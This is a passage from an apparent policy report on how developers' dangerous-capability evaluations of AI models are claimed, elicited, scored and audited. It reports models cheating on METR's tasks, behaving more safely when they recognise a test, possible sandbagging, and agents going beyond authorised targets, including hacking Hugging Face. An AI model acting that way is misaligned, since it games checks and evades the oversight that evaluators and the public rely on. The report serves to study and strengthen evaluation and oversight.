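| Safeguards | Not stated | Off: the testers trained the model to stop refusing |
| Attempts | Not stated | Each person has two days and may submit three plans, and the best one counts |
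| Result that would refute the claim | None | Statistical analysis shows that a rise of 15 points or more is plausible |

Suppose that 10 of the 100 people with web search alone succeed, and 15 of the 100 with the model, an observed rise of 5 percentage points. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval, the usual range of plausible values, runs from about −4 to +14 points, so the claim still holds, but only narrowly.

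Suppose the developer had tested only 20 people in each group, and 2 succeeded in one group and 3 in the other. The observed rise is again 5 points, but the plausible range runs from roughly −15 to +25. This study can't rule out a large effect, so it doesn't support the checkable claim. The developer could still truthfully write that it had not detected a meaningful uplift. Under the original wording, running a smaller and cheaper study makes it easier to write the reassuring sentence.

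The number of attempts matters for automated tests too. If a model solves a task 5% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has about a 40% chance of solving the task at least once in ten attempts. A report that gives only the single-attempt score may be accurate but still mislead readers about the risk from an attacker who can keep trying.

A precise claim can also rest on a test that measures the wrong thing. Writing a plan is easier than making a weapon, so the developer has to explain why success at one is evidence about the other. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Apollo Research, an organization that evaluates AI models, for this kind of justification, in which the evaluator explains how a test stands in for the real danger and how much of that danger the experiments cover. Designing a test by starting from the claim makes the gap between the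 test and the danger easier to see, because someone has to write down each step from the test score to the conclusion.

Some claims can't be tested well in a trial with hundreds of participants. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold depends on whether a model could replace a world-leading specialist, and only a few people can judge that. The developer can still commit beforehand to a rule for deciding. Before experts rated Mythos 5.1, Anthropic could have named the experts' fields and stated how many top ratings would count as crossing the threshold. The decision would still involve judgment, but outsiders could see whether the company had followed its rule.

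The EU Code already requires much of this. Developers must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must describe how they ran and scored each test, how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities, and, where available, how its scores compare with people's. They must also supply at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and list the foreseeable conditions under which their case for releasing the model would no longer hold.

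That last requirement nearly obliges developers to name a result that would refute their safety claim. The AI Office would still have to decide how strictly to read "measurable". If Anthropic's filing under the Code defines the CB-2 threshold the way its public policy does, the definition contains no score that a model could exceed.

### Results with and without safeguards

The rewritten claim describes the model with its refusals removed. For Llama this is the more important test, because Meta lets anyone download the model, and a skilled user can retrain it to stop refusing. For a model that stays on the developer's servers, readers need a matching claim about the product with its safeguards on, such as the share of dangerous requests it answers when skilled attackers try to get around the filters.

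Bowen and colleagues, of the AI safety organization FAR.AI, argue that developers should always report both. They tested four older models on questions about potentially dangerous chemistry. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a weapon might make and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers on chemistry questions | Dangerous requests answered |
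|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

A governance body needs both the knowledge scores and the refusal scores to see that o1 depends on its safeguards and that GPT-4o's were weak. The knowledge scores alone would group o1 with GPT-4o, and the refusal scores alone would group it with Claude and Gemini, although o1 would be more useful to an attacker who got past its safeguards.

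The study is more useful as an illustration of the argument than as a measure of the danger. Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so they used chemistry questions mild enough that the models would answer them. They also call their cut-offs for interpreting the scores arbitrary. In July 2025 they reviewed company reports and found that OpenAI had published results both with and without safeguards for o1, Anthropic only results without safeguards for Claude 3 and 3.5, and Google only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. These companies have released many models since then.

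Publishing detailed scores for dangerous abilities could help an attacker choose a model. Bowen and colleagues suggest that developers at least disclose whether a model exceeds a threshold set in advance, which avoids most of this problem. The EU Code has developers compare the risks with safeguards in place to the risks with the model's abilities fully drawn out, and send the comparison to the AI Office. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require summaries of results but don't specify whether safeguards should be on during the tests.

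### Reporting who tested and under what conditions

A reader also needs to know who ran the test and what they had to work with. Staufer and colleagues propose a standard form for this, the audit card, which a developer can publish separately or include in its system card. It covers six subjects: who the evaluators are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. Throughout, the evaluators must justify their choices and state their assumptions and the limits of their findings.

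Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on leading models, published between 2023 and early 2025. They gave each report 0, 1 or 2 points per item, depending on how fully it covered the item. The average was 0.86. Reports did fairly well at describing what the evaluators tested (1.25) and how (1.15), but poorly at describing the evaluators' access and resources (0.35) and how they were chosen and paid (0.15). Thirteen of the 20 gave no information about access, and 17 gave none about selection and payment.

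Outside evaluators were no more open about selection and payment than the developers. The sample included seven reports by Apollo Research, METR and the British government's AI institute, and all seven scored zero on that item. A disclosure rule therefore has to apply to evaluators as well.

Audit cards could make the American laws more useful. SB 53 requires developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part, which they could do with a list of well-known names. An audit card would also require developers to say whether those evaluators had seen the model without safeguards, how long they had, and who paid them. A reader of the Mythos 5.1 system card could then more easily tell that SecureBio had helped build tests but had not checked Anthropic's decision about the threshold.

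A complete card can describe poor testing. Staufer and colleagues scored how thoroughly the reports described the work, not its quality, so a report that explained why nobody had reviewed its methods could earn full marks for that item. This is sensible for a disclosure form, because readers can discount the result. But if a buyer or regulator rewarded high card scores, filling in cards would become another way for developers to present themselves well.

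### How reporting rules fail

A company can meet a requirement to publish with text that commits it to almost nothing. According to Gallagher, xAI's first draft framework, published in February 2025, was mostly placeholders, and the fuller version came six months after the company's own deadline. A company can also publish a reassuring summary and leave the qualification deep in the report. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex that it was activating the safeguards associated with the model's cybersecurity rating, but conceded on page 29 that the measures might not appear to meet its own framework's standard.

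A required format helps with both problems. A regulator can easily notice an empty box where the developer should have described the result that would refute its claim, and can return the form without judging the model. The regulator can also require the summary to repeat any qualification that affects the conclusion. Companies will still learn to fill the boxes with standard phrases, so someone has to compare the answers across models and developers and ask about the ones that never change.

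A developer that has seen its scores can adjust the threshold, or its interpretation of the threshold, so that the model passes. Gallagher describes no case of a company raising a published number after a model exceeded it, perhaps because few frameworks contain numbers. xAI came closest when it exempted its coding model from the 50% limit on lying. It later released another model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. A company in xAI's position would have had reason to aim for a number just under the limit, though the score doesn't prove that xAI did.

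The American laws allow a developer to publish a material change to its framework, with a justification, up to 30 days after making it. A company could therefore change a threshold, release a model under the new one and explain the change afterwards. The EU Code is stricter. It requires a developer to settle its first framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and to log later changes with dates and reasons. But the developer may already have its test results when it settles the framework.

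A governance body could close this gap by having developers file each threshold, and the models it covers, before testing begins. It should let developers change thresholds later, since researchers keep learning which abilities matter. A developer that changes a threshold can report the model's result against both the old one and the new one.

Bowen and colleagues found no reported safety evaluation for R1, a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek that anyone can download. Google's updated Deep Think mode is a less clear case. Google promised in its framework to run new evaluations after a material increase in performance, and Deep Think scored 84.6% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google eventually mentioned further tests, which may have been thorough, but outsiders could not see what it had tested or found.

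Leaving out unfavorable tests can also make an unsafe model look safe, even if every published figure is true. Suppose a dangerous model has a 30% chance of passing any one test by luck. A developer that commits to a single test has a 30% chance of publishing a false reassurance. If it runs five independent tests and reports only the best result, the chance rises to 83%.

The remedy is for the developer to file a list of planned tests before testing starts. In its final report, the developer then accounts for each test, including any it dropped or could not finish, and adds any it ran later. Readers then know which results to expect and have better reason to treat a missing one as bad news. The EU Code's requirement to report all relevant results is only a partial remedy, because the developer still judges which results are relevant.

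A developer could get around the list by trying out tests privately and filing only the ones it expects to pass. The forms would not reveal this, so to find the trial runs, officials would need the company's computing logs or an employee willing to report them. SB 53 protects such employees from retaliation in some cases.

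## Testing whether results show what a model can do

A developer can file a precise claim, run every test on its list, publish all the results, and still be wrong about its model. A claim that a model gives no meaningful help with a weapon is about the most help a skilled and patient user could get from it, but a test shows only what one team got with certain tools in a certain amount of time. If the model succeeds at a task, the testers know it has the ability, but if it fails, they may just not have found the way to elicit it. A low score is therefore good evidence of safety only if the testers tried hard to elicit the ability.

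### How testers draw out a model's best performance

In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests of whether language models can find and exploit flaws in software. One group of tests involved buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than it can hold. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo got the top score on that group, 0.05 out of 1. Meta concluded that models were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defense "in their present states". Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, then reran the tests.

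Meta had given the model the program's source code and asked for a single answer, with no room to show any reasoning. Glazunov and Brand let the model reason at length, search the code, run scripts and watch the program in a debugger. The model could take up to 16 steps, adjusting after seeing the result of each, and software checked whether its answer worked. They also repeated Meta's original version, so readers can separate the effect of better tools from that of extra attempts.

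| Setup for GPT-4 Turbo | Score with 1 attempt | With 10 attempts | With 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's original prompt | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Reasoning and tools | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Reasoning and tools helped more than repeated attempts. Twenty attempts with the original prompt produced only partial solutions, while one attempt with tools solved most of the tests.

Small changes to the prompt can matter almost as much. Meta's prompt didn't mention that the program had a security flaw to exploit. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying so, the score of Google's small model Gemini 1.5 Flash, given 20 attempts, rose from 0.26 to 0.72. A real attacker would have told the model this from the start. On a second group of tests, which involved crashing a program by corrupting its memory, doubling the limit to 32 steps also raised the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 0.60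 to 0.76.

Better tools do not give a model abilities it lacks. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, scored 0.21 on the buffer overflow tests with tools and 20 attempts, and 0.19 without tools. Glazunov and Brand suspected that the missing sentence had held the model back, but they also found that small models struggled to use several tools in sequence.

For dangerous subjects, testers also need a version of the model without safeguards. In its 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic reported using such a version in its weapons tests when one was available. It also reported giving the model tools, studying the model's failures to improve the prompts, and taking the best of several answers.

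The value of repeated attempts follows from simple arithmetic. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A model that succeeds 15% of the time has about a 39% chance of at least one success in three attempts, 56% in five, 80% in ten and 96% in twenty. The chance for ten attempts, for example, is 1 − 0.85¹⁰.

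The formula can also exaggerate the benefit of repeated attempts. Suppose a model always solves the same 15 tasks out of 100 and never solves the others. Its score is 15% after one attempt and still 15% after ten. Real models fall somewhere between this case and the one the formula assumes. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.36 on the memory corruption tests with one attempt and 0.69 with ten, whereas the formula gives 0.99 for ten. A governance body should therefore ask for scores measured at several numbers of attempts instead of accepting scores calculated from the first attempt.

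Scoring a model by the best of ten attempts makes sense when the user can tell which attempt worked. A hacker, for example, can see a program crash. But someone who asks a model for ten laboratory procedures may have no easy way to find the good one, so the average quality of the answers matters more to them.

### When better testing raised the scores

Zach Stein-Perlman used the Meta case and two others in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, which AI Lab Watch published in June 2025. The other two cases involved tests of AI research skills, and one used RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems from METR.

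| Test | Developer's score | Higher score | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench subset, Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21 (Anthropic) | 0.51 (METR) | The tester and its setup |
| Meta's buffer overflow tests, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.05 (Meta) | 1.00 (Project Zero) | Reasoning, tools and more attempts |
| Google DeepMind's AI research test | About 0.15 | About 0.72 (recalculated by Google DeepMind) | Allowing for several attempts |

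The Meta case is the best documented, because Glazunov and Brand published their setup and reproduced the original scores before changing anything. The RE-Bench gap is harder to explain. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, and Stein-Perlman only assumed that weaker elicitation was the cause. Still, Anthropic's next model, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24 in the company's own test, and the gap between the two testers' scores was ten times the gap between the two models' scores. In the Google DeepMind case, the result nearly quintupled after the company changed how it calculated the score.

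None of these developers had overlooked a dangerous model. Stein-Perlman agreed that the models in Meta's study lacked dangerous cyber capabilities, and Glazunov and Brand thought that models still had to improve substantially before they would be much use to security researchers. Google DeepMind kept its conclusion after the recalculation because it had set its alert threshold above human performance. The cases show how much a score can change and that a developer can reach the right conclusion from a test that didn't support it, but not how often this happens. Stein-Perlman called the examples cherry-picked and wrote that public information was too limited for a systematic analysis.

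Developers' scores have held up well where outsiders can check them. The research group Epoch AI reran GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, on leading models from several companies and found no significant differences from the published results. For instance, OpenAI had reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. This agreement suggests that developers know how to test well. But because developers want high scores on GPQA, it is little evidence of how hard they try when a low score suits them.

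Since then, the opposite problem has become common, with tests too easy for the models taking them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* lists a success rate of 0.97 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a pass/fail version of RE-Bench. Once a model nearly completes a test, the result can no longer rule out a dangerous ability or show how far the model's ability extends beyond the test. Epoch AI also reviewed developers' biological tests and found that about 40% of Anthropic's, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's were benchmarks, which models quickly came close to completing.

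A developer may then be tempted to keep using a test that no longer works. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic wrote that it no longer considered its selection of laboratory-skill questions valid for ruling out danger. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic left this warning out of its report on the Claude 4 models and stated only that the models were below the threshold on the same test.

### The same model under two setups

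Reports in 2026 describe the test setup in more detail, at least in places. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 gave the time and computing budget for Dyno's sequence-design task, so outside reviewers could criticize that budget. The fullest public comparison of setups comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The test has nothing to do with weapons, but its results show how much a tester's choices can affect a score.

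A model plays these games through a harness, the software that controls which tools the model can use and what it remembers. ARC Prize, the organization that runs the test, uses a deliberately simple harness for every model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every time. When the record of the game grew too long, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

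OpenAI changed the settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarized old material instead of losing it, as it does in OpenAI's own products. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to the news site The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it excludes such provider-specific settings from its official scores to keep comparisons fair.

By September 2026 ARC Prize was reporting results with both the standard harness and one adapted to OpenAI's models. OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a score of 100% in ARC Prize's results table, but Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that it achieved this only with the adapted harness. With the standard harness it scored 70.3%, according to an ARC Prize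 figure that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

ARC Prize found an even wider gap when it varied how much GPT-6 Astra reasoned before acting. The model scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning level with the adapted harness, but between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard one. A tester who chose the standard harness and a low reasoning level would have reported 17.5% for a model that could score 98% at that same level. The adapted runs were also cheaper, so higher spending doesn't explain the difference.

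According to ARC Prize, the standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the adapted one shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A governance body that wants to rule out a dangerous ability needs results from an adapted harness, and should require the best setup the developer knows. It can also ask for a standard setup to track progress from one model to the next.

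Comparing results from different harnesses can badly mislead readers. ARC Prize's policy is to label the harness for each result, yet its summary table lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% in the same column. That looks like an increase of 92 points, but with the standard harness for both models it is about 55. OpenAI was advertising its model's intelligence and put the 99.9% at the top of its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. A company trying to show that a model is harmless would have reason to prefer the standard harness, because it gives a lower score.

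### When the model cheats on the test

METR estimates how long a task a model can complete on its own. It gives the model software tasks and measures each task's length by roughly how long it would take a skilled person. The model's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For example, a model with a ten-hour horizon would complete about half of the tasks that take a person ten hours.

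In June 2026, METR reported on its attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, under an agreement that let OpenAI review the report before publication. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, access to the model's private reasoning and a guide to setting up its harness. Despite these unusually good conditions, METR couldn't produce a figure it trusted.

The obstacle was cheating, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR then calculated the time horizon in three ways.

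| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

At 40 hours a week, the interval for the middle estimate runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

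The way testers score cheating can greatly change a model's success rate. In an invented example, a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. If the testers exclude the tasks where it cheated, the rate is 60%, but it rests on only five results.

METR concluded that none of the three figures was a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to do it properly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do, and gives a result far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR also thinks that the wording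 of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a different tester might have found a different rate.

Testers can sometimes repair a faulty test and run it again. Glazunov and Brand noticed that some of Meta's memory corruption tests had an unintended easy solution. After they removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55. But repairs take time, and a model may find another shortcut.

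METR instead relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI progress. It judged from these that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research. It therefore didn't believe that the model could fully automate AI research, or that it met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.

This judgment was reasonable, but it was weaker evidence than a measurement. The benchmark scores came from the developer, and a trend is least useful when a model departs from it. Less than two months after GPT-5.6 Sol appeared in ARC Prize's table, GPT-6 Astra raised the standard ARC-AGI-3 score from 7.8% to 62.7%. Puzzle games are a different kind of task, but a governance body that relied on trends could miss a similar jump in a more dangerous field.

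METR found the visible cheating reassuring in one respect. OpenAI had noticed such behavior in its own use of the model and told METR, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

### Leaked questions and recognized tests

A model can also do well on a test because it has seen the answers. Developers train models on vast amounts of text, which may include the questions in a public benchmark, a problem researchers call contamination. It makes a product look better than it is, and on a test of dangerous abilities it makes the model look more dangerous. That error is less safe than it may seem, because the developer can use contamination as an excuse to dismiss any high score as memorized.

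The usual remedy is to keep some questions secret. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organization reports top scores only on task sets that it withholds wholly or partly from the public. For CyberSecEval 2, Meta instead generated new programs, so that models could not have memorized the solutions. Secret questions also prevent developers from training their models on the test, a temptation that grows once rewards depend on the score.

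Keeping test questions secret means that readers can't judge them and have to trust whoever holds them. A developer that holds its own secret test can't offer much reassurance, so an outside party should keep the questions. That party also has to control where the test runs, since sending the questions to a model on the developer's servers may reveal them to the developer.

Hidden questions don't help if the model can recognize a test. Apollo Research (2026) describes evaluation awareness as the ability to tell a test from real use and to behave differently during the test, for instance more safely. A model capable of deception could look harmless to evaluators and act differently after release.

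Models increasingly show signs of recognizing when they are being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported such signs in 1–2% of cases for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for an experimental model. Researchers have also manipulated this awareness directly, and models did more covert harm when it was removed and less when it was added. This supports the claim that recognizing a test makes a model behave well, and it is better evidence than a correlation.

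The size of the error depends on how often the model recognizes the test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real cases but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 20% of the tests, evaluators will see misbehavior in 8% of them, which is close to the real rate. If it recognizes 95%, they will see misbehavior in 0.5%.

A large improvement on a behavior test is hard to interpret. After its agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. The drop could mean that GPT-6 Astra behaves much better or that it is better at noticing this kind of test.

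A model that recognizes a test might also distort the measurement of its ability by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. Chen, Ghersengorin and Conitzer (2025) argue that tests will stay informative only if evaluators allow for a model that understands its situation and reasons strategically. Evaluators then have to ask what a model with something to hide would do on their test, and whether the result would look any different.

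Much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading the reasoning that models write before they answer. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, warns that competition could lead developers to build models whose reasoning people can't read, and recommends minimum standards to prevent this. While people can still read the reasoning, a governance body can require developers to report how often a model mentions being tested, and to give its score with and without those runs. The reported figure may undercount how often the model recognizes a test, because it may do so without mentioning it.

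### A rule for accepting a result

Before it accepts a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, a governance body can apply four conditions.

1. The developer files the tests, the setup, the number of attempts and the treatment of cheating before testing begins.
2. It reports each result as a range, and the whole range lies below the danger threshold under every defensible way of scoring.
3. An outside tester reruns a sample of the tests, first as the developer ran them and then with any improvements it can find, and gets results that also lie below the threshold.
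4. The testers may report that they could not measure the ability, and the governance body does not treat that finding as a pass.

Anthropic set some of its criteria in advance for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one trial, volunteers spent up to 12 hours planning how to acquire a biological weapon, some of them with the model's help. Anthropic preregistered that an average score of 80% among those using the model would indicate dangerous capability. In a test of virology tasks, it treated a score below 50% as ruling the danger out, above 80% as confirming it, and anything between as requiring more evidence. The model scored 69.7%, and Anthropic reported that the test alone was inconclusive.

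The planning trial also shows why ranges matter. Among participants from an outside firm, those without the model scored 24% ± 9 and those with it scored 50% ± 21. Anthropic calculated that the model had raised the score by a factor of 2.1, which is below the limit of 2.8 for acceptable risk. If the margins describe the uncertainty in each average, the true average with the model could have been 71%, and the factor would then be about 3, which is above the limit.

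A range is just as important when the model never succeeds. If a model fails all of ten independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 100 failures, the upper limit is 3%. An attacker who could make 100 attempts with a 3% chance each would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The number of attempts in the test should therefore reflect how many a real attacker could make.

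GPT-5.6 Sol's results show why a finding has to hold under more than one scoring method. Suppose a governance body had set a limit of 100 hours and the developer had submitted a result scored by METR's usual method, which counts cheating as failure. The model would have passed, with a range of 5 to 40 hours. If the cheating attempts are left out, the range extends far above 100 hours, and if they are counted as successes, the estimate itself is above the limit. Because the outcome depends on how cheating is scored, the right finding would be "not measurable".

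The outside tester should first repeat the developer's test exactly, as Glazunov and Brand did with Meta's. If the scores don't match, someone has made a mistake or left something out of the report. If they match, the tester can add tools or attempts, and any increase in the score shows how much the developer's setup understated what the model can do. If the increase puts the score over the threshold, the governance body should use the higher score, because an attacker could find the same improvements.

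This procedure will make testing slower and more expensive, but a governance body doesn't need all of it for every model. It can skip the procedure when a developer concedes that its model has the ability, and a model that scores far below the threshold with a strong setup may need only a small rerun. The full procedure is worth doing when a developer wants to release a model without extra safeguards and the results are close to the threshold.

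Accepted results should also expire. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, suggests retesting a system after significant changes, such as new tools or a longer context window, and after outside developments that let users get more from the model. In the 2024 cyber tests, for example, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 without any change to the model.

### What follows when measurement fails

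If a model might have a dangerous ability and nobody can measure it, the safest default is to require the same protections as if the model had it. OpenAI took this approach to biological risk with ChatGPT agent in 2025. This approach burdens legitimate users, such as biologists whose harmless questions the filters block. A governance body can reduce that burden by giving vetted users fuller access and setting a date for a new test.

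Restrictions on customers don't protect against every danger. METR was trying to find out whether GPT-5.6 Sol could automate AI research, and the people best placed to use that ability work at OpenAI. For this kind of threshold, protections would have to cover the developer's internal use, for example through closer monitoring or a limit on how much research the model may do without human review.

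A governance body may sometimes decide, as METR did, that other evidence is good enough. It should then record the decision as a judgment, name the evidence and state what would change its mind. Calling the decision a test result would give later readers more confidence than the evidence supports.

The consequences of a "not measurable" finding also affect how hard developers and testers try to measure. If the finding let a developer release its model as planned, the developer would be better off with a broken test than with a working one that might give a bad result. Requiring protections until someone produces a usable result gives the developer a reason to pay for better tests. Testers should have to report what they tried, why it failed and what they would need to succeed, so that the finding doesn't become an excuse to stop trying. They also need to be able to report that a test failed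 without risking their next contract, since a developer in a hurry would much prefer a number.

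## Choosing, paying and checking the auditor

In most industries, the audited company chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to rehire the auditor, so an auditor can lose a client by writing an unfavorable report. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), four economists wrote that they knew of no market that worked otherwise. They tested an alternative on factories in India, and their experiment provides some of the best evidence on how to reward auditors for honesty.

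### When the company hires its own auditor

In an invented example, an auditor makes a profit of $1 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for four more years. It has a 90% chance of keeping the contract if its report is favorable and a 50% chance if it isn't. An honest unfavorable report therefore costs the auditor an average of 0.4 × $4 million, or $1.6 million. If a false favorable report has a one in five chance of being exposed, honesty pays better only if the auditor expects exposure to cost it more than $8 million.

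If a governance body assigns the auditor instead, and the report has no effect on the auditor's future work, the $1.6 million temptation disappears. The auditor can still save money by skipping some of the work, but if the saving is $300,000, a penalty of just over $1.5 million is enough to deter it.

Auditors can also bias their reports without meaning to. Duflo and colleagues cite research by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others, who argued that people can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

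Credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay, have the same conflict. Duflo and colleagues describe two studies of it from 2011. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where the companies paid one agency and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. This suggests money influenced the ratings, but a difference alone doesn't show which agency was right. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of complex bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades.

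AI evaluators can have this problem even when they work for free. Developers take part in outside evaluations voluntarily, so an evaluator needs their cooperation to see the next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that this may implicitly pressure evaluators to avoid findings that could lead developers to deny them access.

### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat has required outside audits of its more polluting factories since 1996. Auditors visit each factory three times a year, measure pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the state's pollution regulator. Under the original system, each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Audit teams also needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years. No firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates.

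The prices suggested that many audits were not genuine, because auditors charged less than it cost to take the measurements. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480), while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000.

The economists worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, in 2009 and 2010. The reform had four parts:

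1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

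Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of factories under the old system, where auditors did not expect to be checked. Those auditors had reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limits, but the colleges found that only 56% were, so the auditors had falsely reported compliance in about 29% of cases.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
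| Readings falsely reported as compliant | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings of airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. These firms reported more pollution at the factories in the reformed system, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest auditors.

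Factories in the reformed system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings normally vary). Almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This is probably because the regulator rarely threatened closure or cut off the power when a factory was slightly over a limit, but did one or the other more than 70% of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit. The average reduction also depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the old system. It falls to 0.14 when the highest 0.5% of readings are capped, although the researchers had evidence that those readings were genuine.

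The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water.

### Why the parts can't be separated

Every factory in the reformed group got all the reforms together, and the sample was too small to test each one separately. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the flat fee, the spot checks or the pay for accuracy.

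Duflo and colleagues give reasons to expect each part to be weak without the others. If nobody checks the work, an auditor can keep a higher fee without doing more, or pass some of it back to the factory. If factories choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings in business even with spot checks. If the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring, even an assigned auditor has a reason to invent the numbers.

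There is some evidence about individual parts of the new system. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution levels that auditors reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations compared with the old system. But pay for accuracy started at the same time for everyone, so the rise might be due to something else that changed then. Auditors whose work had recently been spot-checked at an old-system factory also reported more accurately at other old-system factories, perhaps because they realized that those reports might be checked too.

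Gujarat's old rules on qualifications, rotation and certificates did not keep auditors honest. A governance body that only accredits AI auditors and limits how long they serve one developer would resemble that failed system more than the reform.

The same economists were also running an experiment in which the regulator inspected some factories more often. They left those factories out of the pollution comparison, so extra inspections can't explain the result. In a related study, they found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat's old market, but the extra income was evidently too small to keep most auditors honest. The trial lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that auditors might later have begun to collude with the people checking them.

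### What spot checks catch

If each result has a 20% chance of being measured again, and a repeat always exposes a false result, a single false result goes undetected 80% of the time. The chance that five false results all go undetected is 0.8⁵, or about one in three. The table also covers a 10% chance of exposure, as when a second party repeats 20% of the results but recognizes only half of the false ones among them.

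| Chance of exposing each false result | One false result escapes | Five all escape | Ten all escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 20% | 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |

Random checks work well against auditors who falsify results routinely, as many did in Gujarat, but badly against one who falsifies a single important result. An AI audit may depend on a single finding, such as whether a model has reached Anthropic's CB-2 threshold for novel weapons. A governance body should have a second party repeat every test whose result could change the decision, and check the rest at random.

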